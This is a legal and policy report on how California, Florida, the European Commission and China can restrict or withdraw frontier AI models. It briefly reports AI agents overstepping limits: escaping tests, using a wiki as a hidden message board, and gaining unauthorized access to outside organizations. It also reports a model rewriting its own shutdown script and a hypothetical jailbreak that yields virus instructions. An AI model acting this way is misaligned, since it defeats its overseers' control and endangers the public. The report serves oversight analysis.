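To get an order before trial, a party in California ordinarily has to show that it will probably win and that it would suffer more without the order than the other side would with it. But in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the California Supreme Court held that when a government enforces a law that specifically allows injunctions and shows that it will probably win, the judge must presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. If the defendant then shows that the order would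 cause it grave or irreparable harm, the judge must weigh the two harms against each other.

OpenAI could probably show that a long halt to development would do it grave harm. Bonta would then need evidence that more escapes are likely despite the changes OpenAI has made since July. At trial, he would also need to show that the danger is continuing, because injunctions are meant to prevent future harm rather than punish past conduct. No ruling in the case had been reported by early December.

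If Bonta won an order, OpenAI could appeal. In California, an appeal generally suspends an order to do something new, but not an order to stop doing something. OpenAI might therefore be able to put off building a better monitoring system until the appeal was over, but a ban on testing without one would take effect immediately.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating similar questions. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the agency confirmed subpoenas to both companies over possible consumer-protection violations. The FTC can ask a federal judge for an injunction, or it can hold a hearing and issue its own order, which the company can appeal to a federal appeals court. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss commissioners for pursuing a case he dislikes or refusing to pursue one he wants. He cannot dismiss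 state attorneys general, most of whom are elected.

### What state AI laws add

Florida and California are using laws that apply to any business. State lawmakers have also written statutes specifically for frontier AI. Those now in force or about to take effect have no general ban on releasing a dangerous model, although two earlier versions included one.

SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have forbidden a developer to release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties. The attorney general could have asked a judge for an injunction. The developer would have first decided whether the risk was reasonable, but a court could have overruled that decision. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of their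 use, and could give the public a false sense of security.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which included a similar ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amendments removed the ban and replaced much of the text with disclosure rules closer to California's.

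| | Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, 30% for later violations |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | Yes | $10 million, $30 million for later violations |
| SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | No | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, as amended (in force from January 2027) | No | $1 million, $3 million for later violations |

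California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and publish information about a new model when they release it. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties. A company can be fined for releasing a model in breach of its own framework, but the statute gives no official the power to block the release.

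In February 2026, the watchdog group the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the law requires little of a company, basically just that it adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

Since the company writes its own plan, it can also choose what the state can enforce. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain called it a watered-down version of the company's older Preparedness Framework. The older document committed OpenAI to stop developing a model once it reached a critical capability in certain areas, such as hacking. The newer one has no such commitment and mostly covers models that OpenAI offers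 to outsiders.

California's attorney general could still use SB 53 to try to stop a release. He could argue that a release in breach of the company's own framework also violates the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful" practices, and ask for an injunction. A long-standing New York law likewise lets that state's attorney general seek an injunction against repeated illegal conduct in business. However, a judge might only order the company to follow its framework, and allow the release once it had. The AI statutes help mainly by providing evidence, since they require a developer to state publicly what it will do and to report serious incidents to the state.

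### What federal pre-emption could remove

The FRONTIER Act's pre-emption clause would replace some state rules with federal ones. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are the state laws most at risk, because they cover much the same subjects as the federal bill, including developers' safety rules and incident reports. If they were displaced, the states would lose useful information but little direct power over releases.

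The general laws behind the Florida and California suits matter more. A clause that displaced only statutes written for AI developers would not block either suit, but one that covered any state "requirement" about catastrophic risk could displace much more state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal law barring additional state "requirements" for medical devices also blocked a patient's negligence claims, because those claims would impose their own safety duties.

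An order telling OpenAI how to contain its agents would look much like a state safety requirement. Florida's claims about minors would be safer from preemption because they have little to do with catastrophic risk. Claims that OpenAI lied to its customers would also be safer. Even under a narrow preemption clause, OpenAI could object if a state court stopped a model that the Commerce Department had examined and decided to leave online. Courts can also set aside state measures that obstruct a federal scheme.

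The 2025 agreements have the best chance of surviving because OpenAI accepted them voluntarily. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), the Supreme Court held that a federal airline law barred customers' claims under Illinois's consumer-fraud statute but allowed them to sue over the airline's own contractual promises. California could likewise argue that the memorandum is OpenAI's own promise. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause would not block the agreements, since it restricts only federal officials. If California's argument succeeded, OpenAI would still have a committee that could halt its models and a state official who could go to court to protect that power, while its competitors would have neither.

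## The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The European Commission, the European Union's executive, can tell a developer to take a model off the EU market without going to court, whereas Florida and California must persuade a judge before restricting one. A developer that objects has to persuade a court to reverse the Commission's decision. The Commission has held this power under the EU's AI Act of 2024 since August 2, 2026. By early December, it had formally demanded information from developers but had not publicly restricted any model.

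### Duties without approval

A developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a general-purpose AI model, the EU AI Act's term for a model that can perform a wide range of tasks. The developer must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of the model's training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law.

The Act imposes heavier duties on models with "systemic risk". The definition, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, covers risks that are specific to the most capable models, could significantly affect the EU market, public health, safety, security or fundamental rights, and could spread at scale. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The developer of such a model must test it (including with adversarial methods), reduce its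 systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. The Commission may therefore hear of a model months before its release, but the developer doesn't have to wait for an answer.

National regulators oversee most AI products, but the Commission has exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*. It acts through its AI Office. Providers' duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers a year later. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* notes that models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Developers have since replaced most of those models, so this exception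 affects few frontier models.

### From an alert to a recall

Under *Article 90* of the AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The Commission has recruited 60 experts, so at full strength 31 would have to agree. The Commission can also start an inquiry without an alert.

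*Article 91* lets the Commission demand documents and information, *Article 92* lets it test the model, and *Article 93* lets it request measures, including removal from the market. Each step requires a different finding:

| Step | Who acts | Finding needed |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Scientific panel | Reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level |
| Information request | Commission | The information is necessary to assess compliance |
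| Evaluation | AI Office, after consulting the member states' AI Board | The information already gathered is insufficient, or the office is investigating systemic risks |
| Request to comply with the basic duties | Commission | The request is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Request to reduce a risk | Commission | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk |
| Request to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Commission | The request is "necessary and appropriate" |

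The text of Article 93 requires the Commission to evaluate a model before asking its developer for a better filter, but not before asking the developer to withdraw the model. A developer would argue that withdrawal is a last resort, available only when milder measures have failed. The Commission would reply that the article lists its powers separately. The developer has the better argument in practice, because EU courts require officials to choose the least burdensome measure that works. Without testing the model, the Commission would struggle to show that milder measures were not enough.

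Before making any of these requests, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding by a formal decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

Unlike the Commerce Department's settlement with Anthropic, the Commission's procedural rules specify when it can reopen a fining case it has closed. It can do so if the developer breaks its commitments or gave misleading information, or if the risks change significantly. However, the Act doesn't clearly allow a fine for breaking a commitment, because it allows fines for ignoring a measure the Commission "requested", and the developer offers commitments itself.

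### The procedural rules and interim measures

The Commission adopted those rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), on July 20, and they took effect on August 10. They let the Commission demand a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that it can't see what the Commission's testers are trying.

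The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, and the developer can object that an expert isn't independent.

The rules also give the Commission something close to a power to block a release. Before it opens a fining case, it can order interim measures, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also have made a provisional (*prima facie*) finding, supported by the evidence at first sight, that the developer has broken the Act. The rules set no maximum duration for these measures.

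A developer could argue that the Commission lacks this power. The Act authorizes the Commission to write detailed rules for evaluations and for fining procedures, and neither authorization mentions halting a model. EU law doesn't let the Commission use implementing rules to add powers to a statute. The Commission could cite *Camera Care v Commission* (1980), in which the Court of Justice found that the Commission had an implied power to order interim measures in competition cases, although the regulation then in force didn't mention one.

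The Commission's position is fairly strong for a model already on sale, because Article 93 allows the same restriction anyway. It is weaker for an unreleased model, because the Commission would have to identify a duty that the developer had already broken, and many duties begin only when the model reaches the market.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, entered into force on July 27, 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not postpone or amend the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

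The AI Office has also gained powers over products. The AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a finished product such as a chatbot. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the office alone now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own model, so it is responsible for both ChatGPT and the model it runs on.

The powers over AI systems are better drafted than those over models. For systems, the AI Office can "order" a company to comply, inspect its premises in the EU and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover until it obeys. The rules on models refer to requests and provide for ordinary fines. Article 101 mentions "periodic" penalties in its rules for calculating the amount of a penalty, but never authorizes them.

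If a dangerous model reaches the public only through its developer's chatbot, the AI Office might therefore prefer to act against the chatbot. But it would have to show that the chatbot broke a rule for AI systems or presented a risk of the kind those rules cover, and the Omnibus postponed the most demanding of those rules. Action against the chatbot also wouldn't apply to other companies' products built on the same model.

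### The first requests and the escaped agents

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that they went to more than 30 companies, mainly ones that weren't already in informal contact with the office. The requests covered safety and security, copyright, and transparency.

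On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". A journalist had asked him about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, including the use of an Austrian wiki as a message board.

In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. The office was asking about the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations.

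Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission could open formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Two days later, the Commission was still "currently assessing" the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Constantin (2026) wrote in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the EU AI Act applies to these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore argue that the Act does not cover an agent that escapes from a test of an unreleased model. A developer might use the testing exclusion in the AI Kill Switch Act in a similar way.

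The Commission could answer that a developer must also reduce the systemic risks that arise from a model's development. But that duty applies to models with systemic risk, and it would have little effect if every model were exempt until its release. The Commission's argument is strongest if the escaped agents ran on a model that customers in the EU could already use. It could then argue that the company had failed to control a model on the market, wherever the failure happened.

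### The right to be heard and the limits on fines

Article 94, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, gives model developers the procedural rights that manufacturers have under a 2019 EU regulation on product safety checks. Officials must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to appeal. They must also give the company at least ten working days to respond before acting. In an urgent case they can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

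Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must first find that the developer intentionally or negligently broke the Act, ignored a request for information or a requested measure, gave false or incomplete information, or refused access to a model.

The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The developer can then ask to see the file. Its own staff get the documents cited in the findings, with business secrets removed, while outside lawyers and experts it names can normally see the rest without redactions. The developer cannot see the Commission's internal documents or its correspondence with national authorities, so it might never learn, for example, that officials had discussed its case with a trade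 ministry.

### Annulment and interim relief

The Court of Justice of the European Union can review all of the Commission's decisions under the Act, according to Recital 169 (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). Under Article 263 of the EU treaty, a company can ask the General Court to annul a decision addressed to it. It has two months from notification to do so, plus ten days that the court's rules add for distance. The losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

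The judges can annul a decision if the Commission lacked the power to make it, skipped an essential procedural step, broke EU law or used its powers for an improper purpose. On technical questions they normally look for a manifest error. Since *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), they have also checked that the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete enough to support the conclusion. A developer whose own tests contradict the Commission's would therefore face roughly the same difficulty as under American arbitrary-and-capricious review.

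The judges can review fines more closely than restrictions on a model, and they have much more freedom to change them. Their "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines lets them replace the Commission's figure with their own, even a higher one. They can't replace a restriction with one of their own, for example by requiring a stronger filter instead of a withdrawal. They can only annul it, in whole or in part, and the Commission can then adopt a new one that avoids the same mistake.

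Under Article 278 of the treaty, a lawsuit doesn't suspend the measure, but the court can order a suspension. Article 279 allows it to order other interim measures. To get either, the developer must show that it has a plausible legal case and that it would suffer serious, irreparable harm before the final judgment. The judge must then weigh the interests on both sides. Lost revenue rarely counts as irreparable, because the company can be compensated later, unless it might not survive the loss.

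Amazon briefly met this test in 2023, when the General Court's president suspended the company's duty under another EU law to publish an archive of advertisements. Six months later, the vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed the order because the public interest outweighed Amazon's commercial interest. An AI developer would find it even harder to show that its interests should prevail if the Commission had credible evidence that the developer's model could help someone kill people.

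### Whether a request can be challenged

Article 263 excludes recommendations and opinions from judicial review. Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" a developer to restrict its model. Elsewhere in the Act, the Commission makes commitments binding "by decision", and the Omnibus lets the AI Office "order" changes to an AI system. A court could infer from this difference in wording that legislators meant a request to be weaker. In *Belgium v Commission* (2018), the Court of Justice refused to review a recommendation on online gambling because the Commission had not intended it to be binding.

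But since *IBM v Commission* (1981), the Court has asked whether a measure has binding legal effects that clearly change the company's legal position, whatever the measure is called. A developer that ignores an Article 93 request can face a fine of 3% of its turnover, while ignoring a recommendation carries no such risk. In *Deutsche Post v Commission* (2011), the Court allowed a challenge to a demand for information in a state-aid inquiry, a far milder measure than removing a product from sale.

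A formal request to restrict a model is therefore very probably reviewable. The Commission might argue that the request is only a step towards a fine, and that the developer should wait and contest the fine instead. The developer would then have to either comply and lose its European customers, or defy the request and risk a large fine to get a hearing.

The developer should sue within the deadline even if it is unsure whether the request is reviewable. Under the Court's decision in *TWD Textilwerke Deggendorf* (1994), a company that clearly could have challenged a measure directly, but didn't, can lose the right to dispute its legality later. A developer that sues over a request that turns out not to be reviewable loses only the cost of the case, but one that fails to challenge a reviewable request may be unable to dispute the restriction when the Commission fines it for disobeying.

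If the Commission made an informal suggestion during a structured dialogue, the developer would almost certainly have nothing to appeal, as happened with the White House's request over GPT-5.6.

### A worked example

Suppose an American company with €20 billion in annual turnover offers a hosted model in the EU. Members of the scientific panel find that a publicly known jailbreak makes the model give usable instructions for growing a dangerous virus. A majority of the panel votes to issue an alert that describes the facts and the panel's reasons.

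The Commission informs the AI Board and asks the company for its safety tests within two weeks. The tests don't cover this jailbreak. After consulting the board, the AI Office evaluates the model, with access to the weights and with logging switched off. The office's experts reproduce the instructions repeatedly, which gives the Commission its "serious and substantiated concern".

In a structured dialogue, the company offers to add a stronger filter within six weeks but refuses to limit access in the meantime. The Commission could accept the offer and make it binding, but it decides that six weeks is too long. It sends the company a draft measure and gives it ten working days to respond. On June 1, it requests that the company stop offering the model in the EU until the filter works.

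The company can comply by blocking connections from EU countries, which is easier than checking users' nationality. Some Europeans will get around the block, and customers elsewhere will keep their access.

The company has until August 11 to seek annulment. It sues in June and asks for a suspension, arguing that the Commission should have restricted only biological questions. The argument is reasonable, since the narrower measure might have worked. But the judge refuses the suspension because the company's harm is mostly lost sales. A final judgment could easily take more than a year.

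The new filter will be ready in mid-July, so asking the Commission to lift the restriction will help the company more than the lawsuit will. But unlike the FRONTIER Act, Article 93 sets no deadline for the Commission to answer and no expiry date for the restriction. If the Commission refused or ignored the request, the company would have to sue again.

If the company had kept selling the model in the EU, the Commission could have started the procedure to fine it up to €600 million.

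### What recall could mean for open weights

Article 93 allows the Commission to request the recall of a "model", but the Act defines recall only for AI systems, as getting the system back from those who use it, taking it out of service or disabling it. A company can do this with a hosted model but not with published weights.

The Act covers free models, because Springlex's text defines making a model available on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A company that publishes weights to attract customers to its other services would clearly meet this definition, but a group of volunteers with no business might not.

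A request to withdraw an open model could still require its developer to delete its own copies from public sites, ask hosting sites to remove others, stop issuing updates and warn known users. Businesses would probably comply, since few would want to rely on a model that the Commission had called dangerous. Criminals would keep their copies, so a recall would mainly remove the model from the people least likely to misuse it, although it would also make the file harder for casual attackers to find.

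Article 93 applies only to the model's provider. If another company retrains the model substantially enough to become a provider, the Commission has to send that company a separate request. People who only store or run the weights are not providers and would have no duty under Article 93 to delete them.

The Commission would therefore have to use its interim powers before publication to have much effect, but it may not know enough by then. Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models promise a safety report, but it is generally not due until they release the model.

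### Independence and trade pressure

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not an independent regulator. Under the Act's definition, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 90* reproduces, every reference to the office means the Commission. The commissioners who would approve a serious measure also manage trade, industry and relations with the United States.

Commissioners have more protection than an American cabinet secretary. The EU treaties forbid them to take instructions from any government, and no member state can dismiss its commissioner. The Commission's president can require a commissioner to resign, and the European Parliament can remove the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote. But each national government chooses its country's candidate, so a commissioner who wants a second term has a reason to keep that government content.

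Trade pressure is the more immediate concern because most frontier developers the Commission might act against are American. In September 2025, Reuters reported that the Commission had held back an antitrust fine on Google while waiting for the United States to cut tariffs on European cars. The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion a few days later, and President Trump threatened a trade investigation in response. The episode suggests that trade officials can delay a decision against an American company but can't always stop it.

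No comparable evidence has emerged under the AI Act. The Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic and reportedly prepared cases against both, although its first requests went mainly to companies outside its informal circle, which might look like leniency towards the largest laboratories. European companies use leading models to find flaws in their own software, which also gives the Commission a respectable reason to hesitate before withdrawing one. The EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra in September, according to Cornelißen.

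Conversely, the Commission might treat an American model more harshly to help a European competitor. The American developer could then allege unequal treatment or a misuse of powers, but it would need evidence of motive, and the Commission can withhold the documents most likely to contain it.

The scientific panel offers some protection against both kinds of pressure. It can gather information on its own initiative, and commissioners would find a reasoned alert from 31 or more experts awkward to ignore. But the Act doesn't require the Commission to act on an alert, publish it, or explain a refusal to act.

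### When the Commission does nothing

A company that builds products on someone else's model has a statutory right to complain to the AI Office about the model's developer. If the complaint leads to a fining case, the Commission must hear the complainant's views before closing the case. Others can use the AI Office's complaint and whistleblower tools, according to Mätzler, but they have no equivalent procedural right.

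Article 265 of the treaty allows lawsuits against an EU institution that fails to act. The applicant must first call on the Commission to act and wait two months. A private applicant must also show that the measure the Commission failed to adopt would have been addressed to the applicant or directly concerned them. A restriction on OpenAI would be addressed to OpenAI, so any other private applicant would have to show direct concern. Member states and the European Parliament don't have to meet this test, but they would still have to identify a duty to act, and Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission choose whether to act.

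A customer harmed by a deal between the Commission and a developer may have a better chance of challenging it. In *Groupe Canal+ v Commission* (2020), the Court of Justice annulled commitments that the film studio Paramount had given, because they effectively overrode a French broadcaster's contractual rights. A European business that lost a contracted service under binding commitments could make a similar claim. The precedent wouldn't help someone who thinks the commitments are too weak, because it protects only contractual rights.

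Under the Omnibus, a national regulator that suspects a violation involving an AI system can ask the AI Office to investigate. The office must say within four months whether it will act and, if not, why. A citizen could therefore try to persuade a regulator in any of the 27 member states to make the request about a chatbot. The Omnibus did not give regulators the same right for the model underlying the chatbot.

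Consumer organizations have another route, which no court has yet tested. The AI Act added itself to the list of EU laws that approved consumer groups can enforce in national courts by asking a judge to stop a violation that harms consumers collectively. A developer would object that only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The group could reply that the list contains no exception for those rules, and that a private lawsuit doesn't take over the Commission's supervisory powers. If courts agreed, a national judge could order a developer to stop breaking the Act even if the Commission chose not to act.

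## China's security assessment and filing before public release

In mainland China, a company must get a filing number from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, before it offers a chatbot to the public. Officials call the procedure *bei'an*, or filing, which ordinarily means giving an authority documents for its records. For public AI services it works as a licence, because officials examine the service first and can withhold the number. China therefore already has a form of the pre-release approval that the Sanders-Casar bill would introduce in the United States. In the EU, by contrast, a developer can launch a model without asking the Commission first.

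### Who has to file

Seven national authorities jointly issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on August 15, 2023. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that the measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, not internal research and use. A laboratory can train a model and let its own staff use it for a year, or offer it only to customers abroad, without filing.

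Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity". The phrase comes from older rules on blogs, chat groups and live streaming. It covers services that let the public express opinions or that could move people to act together, so officials can apply it to almost any public chatbot.

Companies that build an app on someone else's filed model face lighter requirements. They must register with the local cyberspace office and show users the model's name and its filing or registration number.

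### From application to filing number

*Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) describes a de facto dual system, with one filing for algorithms and another for large models. The algorithm filing dates from 2022 rules on recommendation systems. A company submits it within ten working days of launching its service, and officials have 30 working days to accept a complete file. If they reject an incomplete one, they must explain why.

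The large-model filing comes before launch and is much more demanding. The company tests its own service, or hires someone to test it, and writes a security assessment. It sends the assessment to the cyberspace office of its province, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling training data. The provincial office reviews the material and tries out the service. If satisfied, it passes the application to the national CAC, which makes the final decision and issues the filing number.

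Article 17 doesn't explicitly require the company to wait for this number. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on the safety of AI agents, concludes that the article and related rules together require the assessment before public release. Officials apply the rules that way. The CAC can order a company that breaks them to correct the problem or suspend the service.

### The test standard

Since November 1, 2025, companies have had a national standard to test against, GB/T 45654-2025. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than mandatory, but it supports the filing process directly, and a company that ignored it would have little chance of getting a number. The website Tech Jack Solutions lists these pass marks:

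| What the company tests | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | More than 98% acceptable |

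A chatbot can refuse no more than 15 of the 300 test questions it should answer, which include ordinary questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups. A company therefore can't pass by making its chatbot refuse every political question. It has to teach the model which answers are acceptable, which takes more work than blocking a list of banned words.

The company writes the question banks itself, so it can train its model on them. Officials can reduce this problem by asking their own questions. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translated the standard, doubted in its *Cybersecurity Technology* that officials could enforce the stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese developers compete and how quickly they release new models.

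### Approved services and waiting times

The Cyberspace Administration of China's latest list of filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), reports that 1,245 services had completed the national filing and 955 apps had completed local registration by October 31, 2026. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 national filings by the end of 2025, including 446 added that year. The agency therefore accepted more services in the first ten months of 2026 than in all of 2025. These totals include services of every size, only a few of which run on frontier models.

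Beijing officials said in February that filing in the city now took two months on average, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). By then, 216 models had completed the process in the city, which offers companies one-on-one guidance. Filing may take longer in other provinces, and the average probably leaves out companies that had given up or were still waiting.

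Many products reach the public without following the rules. The law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) took action against more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase of a 2026 campaign. That is over six times the number of services and apps on the official lists, though the violations weren't necessarily failures to file.

### Content control and catastrophic risk

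The standard sorts dangers into 31 categories. The refusal questions must cover the 17 that concern discrimination or content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The rest concern commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025) concludes that the Chinese standards reflect leaders' concern about output that the Communist Party finds objectionable.

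Some of this overlaps with public safety. A chatbot that explained how to build a bomb would presumably fail on terrorism or violence. But none of the categories covers whether a model could evade its developer's control, break into a power company's network or help a trained biologist make a dangerous virus. The pass marks would also be too lenient for such dangers. A service can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, which may be tolerable for rude or biased remarks but not for instructions for making nerve agents.

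Chinese officials and their advisers worry about catastrophic risk. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that a framework from TC260, the country's main AI standards committee, reflected growing concern about the abuse of open models and loss of control. The preface to that framework's successor, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (TC260, 2026), warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate. The committee wrote the new framework under the CAC's guidance, but it is advisory and gives officials no new grounds for refusing a filing.

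The law has changed less. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, calls for AI risk monitoring and safety assessments, according to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026). In July, separate rules took effect for AI companions and other services that imitate human interaction. A University of Cologne blog post reports that providers must carry out a security assessment at launch, after major technical changes, and when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The user thresholds are useful because a service can become riskier as it grows, even if the model stays the same.

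*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) argues that China could extend its existing assessments to severe risks. This would be easier than creating a new system because the offices and the filing procedure already exist. But officials who check models' answers to political questions would need different skills, and probably access to the model without its filters.

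### Open weights and exports

The interim measures regulate services rather than model weights, so if a Chinese company publishes a model for download, the filing duty falls on whoever uses it to run a public service in mainland China. A filing also reveals little about the weights, because a hosted service can pass the security assessment with filters that a downloaded copy lacks. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the research group Concordia AI found a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the provider's filters and 40% without them.

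Webster (2026) argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing could certainly stop companies from publishing weights, by legal or other means. He added that it had evidently not considered the risk of recent releases unacceptable. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published its weights 11 days later.

China may become less tolerant of open-weight releases. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a proposal by the law professor Chen Bing. Developers would only have to file basic models, while frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls. Models that bear directly on national security would mostly stay closed. In August this was still a proposal, but the Commerce Ministry had already discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu.

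On October 16, China's Commerce and Science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. The Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) already requires companies to register before they transfer or license a listed technology abroad, and to report the recipient, country, purpose and expected price. It does not require a safety test. Technology that is already open source would be exempt.

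China's proposed revision of its catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports would give new open-source releases automatic licences, according to a Ministry of Commerce spokesperson in CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). It would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with AI. The spokesperson's reasons included preventing attacks on critical infrastructure and keeping AI under human control. These concerns are much closer to catastrophic risks than anything in the filing standard. General-purpose models that are good at hacking would be difficult to classify, since officials could treat them either as ordinary open-source releases or as banned technology.

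A commentary account run by China's state broadcaster said that foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces would not count as an export, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The US Commerce Department took the opposite position on Fable 5. On October 22, six days after the notice, the broadcaster's account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration.

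DeepSeek has since adopted a stricter rule than the law requires. Its policy of December 3 covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). A model approved for the company's hosted service needs separate approval before DeepSeek publishes the weights. But DeepSeek makes both decisions itself and can change the policy.

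### What a refused developer can do

Under Chinese law, a developer can challenge an official decision through administrative reconsideration, which is a review by a government authority, or through a lawsuit. The developer has 60 days to request reconsideration. A challenge to a provincial office's decision would normally go to the provincial government. A challenge to a decision by the national CAC would go to the CAC itself, so the developer would be in the same position as Anthropic, whose only internal appeal was to the department that had restricted it. The reviewer has 60 days to decide and can take 30 more. If the CAC upholds its own decision, the developer can sue or ask the State Council, China's cabinet, for a final ruling.

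A developer can bring an administrative lawsuit within six months of the decision, or within 15 days of losing a reconsideration. On paper, the standard of review favours the developer. The agency has to prove that its decision was lawful. The court can annul a decision that lacks sufficient evidence, breaks required procedure, abuses power or is obviously unreasonable, and can order the agency to decide again. If officials never answer an application, the developer can generally sue after two months.

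Under the Administrative Licensing Law, ministry rules such as the interim measures cannot create a new licence. A refused developer could also argue, then, that if the filing is really a licence, the CAC had no power to create it, and if it is only a record, a refusal shouldn't stop the launch. The CAC could answer that it is carrying out security duties found in higher laws, or that a filing decision doesn't affect the company's rights and so isn't reviewable. The second answer would be hard to reconcile with punishing a company for launching without a filing number.

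The CAC's announcements list completed filings and changes to them, but not refusals, withdrawn applications or appeals, so they can't show how often officials refuse applications or whether any developer has challenged a refusal. Even if no developer had ever sued, this would be weak evidence that developers consider the decisions fair. Officials can send an application back several times for better test questions without formally refusing it, and a company that expects approval in another month has little reason to sue.

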